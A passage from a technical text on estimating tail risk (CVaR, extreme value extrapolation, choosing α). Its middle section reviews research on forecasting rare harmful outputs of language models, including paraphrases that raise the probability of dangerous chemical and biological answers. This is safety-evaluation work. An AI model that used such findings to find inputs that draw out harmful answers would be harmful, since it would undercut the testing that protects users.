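| Tail exponent | VaR at α = 0.0001 | CVaR at α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
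| 0.4 | 6.3 × u | 10.5 × u |
| 0.5 | 10 × u | 20 × u |
| 0.6 | 15.8 × u | 39.6 × u |

The CVaR estimate is 20 times the threshold, but anything from about 10 to 40 times is plausible. This range is too narrow, because the standard error of 0.05 is valid only if losses above u follow an exact power law. Fitting β as well raises the standard error to about 0.15.

Extrapolation also fails if a different process causes the largest losses. Suppose one event in 100,000 produces a loss of 10,000, far more than the other losses. It adds about 1,000 to CVaR at α = 0.0001, but about 90% of samples of 10,000 do not contain it. A tail fitted to one of those samples would describe the ordinary losses correctly but miss most of the risk.

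A fitted tail can also improve estimates at less extreme levels, as in the method of Necir and colleagues. For an exact Pareto tail with index 1.5 and 100 losses above the 1% level, the fitted-tail estimate of CVaR at α = 0.01 has a relative standard error of about 21%. Halving that error would take four times as much data, compared with eight times for the plain estimate.

### Forecasts of rare model behaviour

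Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory to predict how language models behave when they receive many more queries than in testing. Each query has its own probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, and most of the danger comes from the few queries where p is highest. They take the ten highest values of p in the test set, transform each to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the transformed values to the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher p. This implies that −log p for the worst of n queries falls as a power of n.

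Suppose, for illustration, that the worst query in a hundred produces the behaviour with a probability p of about one in nine million (−log p = 16), and the worst in a thousand with a probability of about one in 3,000 (−log p = 8). If −log p keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 100,000 has −log p = 2 and produces the behaviour 14% of the time. A tester can therefore find evidence of rare failures in a small test set that had none, but only by measuring very small probabilities.

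In one set of tests on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, that share fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast based on a log-normal distribution.

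Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. All the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers would violate this assumption.

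That assumption matters because, by Angell and colleagues' estimates, harmless-looking paraphrases could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They used estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good results. This forecast was much easier than those of Jones and colleagues because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for the prediction and could contain paraphrases of the same requests.

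Earlier work estimates how often random inputs make a model choose a particular next token. Wu and Hilton studied tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 in small, one- to four-layer transformers. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model runs and used 4.3 billion runs to compute the reference values. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than direct sampling.

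That ranking depended partly on the scoring. Some estimates were exactly zero, which made the error measure infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used an error measure that stays finite at zero and scored the unadjusted estimates. On the rarest events, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero.

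Parulekar and Liu's method, a staged search through the model's activations, had less bias than the earlier extrapolation method. It usually performed better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate, which was an advantage under Wu and Hilton's measure because that measure penalises an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by 1.4.

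### Cheaper objectives

If better tail data are unavailable, the simplest compromise is a larger α. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces n times the variance of the CVaR estimate from 2,149 to 146 for the index-3 loss. For non-negative losses, CVaR at 0.01 is at most five times CVaR at 0.05, so minimising CVaR at 0.05 still limits CVaR at 0.01. This bound is loose for the index-3 loss, where it is 20.4 and the true CVaR at 0.01 is 7.0.

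Another option is to minimize a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. With 90% of the weight on the mean and 10% on CVaR at α = 0.01, n times the variance of the estimate for the index-3 loss is about 27, which is 36 times the figure for the mean, compared with 2,865 times for CVaR alone. In training, every example contributes to the gradient, so a batch without tail examples still updates the model. However, the weighted sum favors safe tails less strongly than CVaR alone does. With these weights, a reduction of 0.11 in the mean offsets an increase of 1 in CVaR.

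A learner can also train on average loss first and then fine-tune on the tail. The first stage uses every example to learn what ordinary and extreme cases have in common. Changing only a few parameters in the second stage makes it harder for the model to memorise the tail examples. The second stage should still include ordinary examples and recalculate the tail as the model changes. Otherwise the model can get worse on cases that used to be easy, and these become the new tail.

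### Choosing α for a given sample

The purpose of the model should determine which α matters, and the data determine how accurately the learner can estimate CVaR at that α. For a Pareto loss with an index a above 2 and a small α, a relative standard error of ε requires

nα ≈ 2(a − 1) / (a²(a − 2)ε²)

tail losses. At an index of 1.5 the standard error is infinite, so the table uses a different criterion there. It keeps the chance that a single loss raises the estimate by more than the tolerance to about 5%. For the other two indices, the tolerance is two standard errors.

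| Tail index | Tolerance | Tail losses needed | Smallest α with n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 178 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 25% | 28 | 0.003 |
| 2.5 | 10% | 384 | 0.038 |
| 2.5 | 25% | 61 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 15,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 25% | 950 | 0.095 |

Suppose a learner has 10,000 losses, an estimated tail index of 3 and a tolerance of 10%. The table gives α = 0.018. But if the index was estimated from the 100 largest losses, the range within two standard errors is 2.5 to 3.75, so a cautious learner would use the figure for 2.5 and choose α = 0.04. If the application requires the worst 1%, a learner using 2.5 would need about 38,000 random examples, or about 1,900 from a region that has a probability of 5% and contains the whole tail.

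With a tail index of 1.5, a tolerance of 10% and 10,000 examples, no α passes the test, because even the mean fails it. The learner then needs more data, a wider tolerance or a justified assumption about the tail.

Comparing models requires an absolute tolerance instead. For the index-3 loss, n times the variance is roughly α^(−5/3), so α must be at least 0.06 to get a standard error of 0.1 with 10,000 examples.

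### What to report beside a CVaR figure

A CVaR figure means little without α, the sample size and the number of tail losses used to estimate it. For 10,000 losses with tail index 3, a useful report might give a CVaR of 7.0 for the worst 1%, based on 100 tail losses, with a standard error of 0.46. It would also include the largest loss, 21.5, and its contribution to the estimate, about 0.2. If one loss contributes a large part of the total, readers also need the estimate without it to see how much the result depends on that loss.

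The report should state any cap on the losses and any weights or special region used in sampling. If a figure is extrapolated, the report should also give the threshold, the number of losses above it, and the range of CVaR values that the uncertainty in the tail exponent allows. If a serious failure never occurred in n independent trials, the report should give 3/n as the upper limit on its rate instead of giving the rate as zero.
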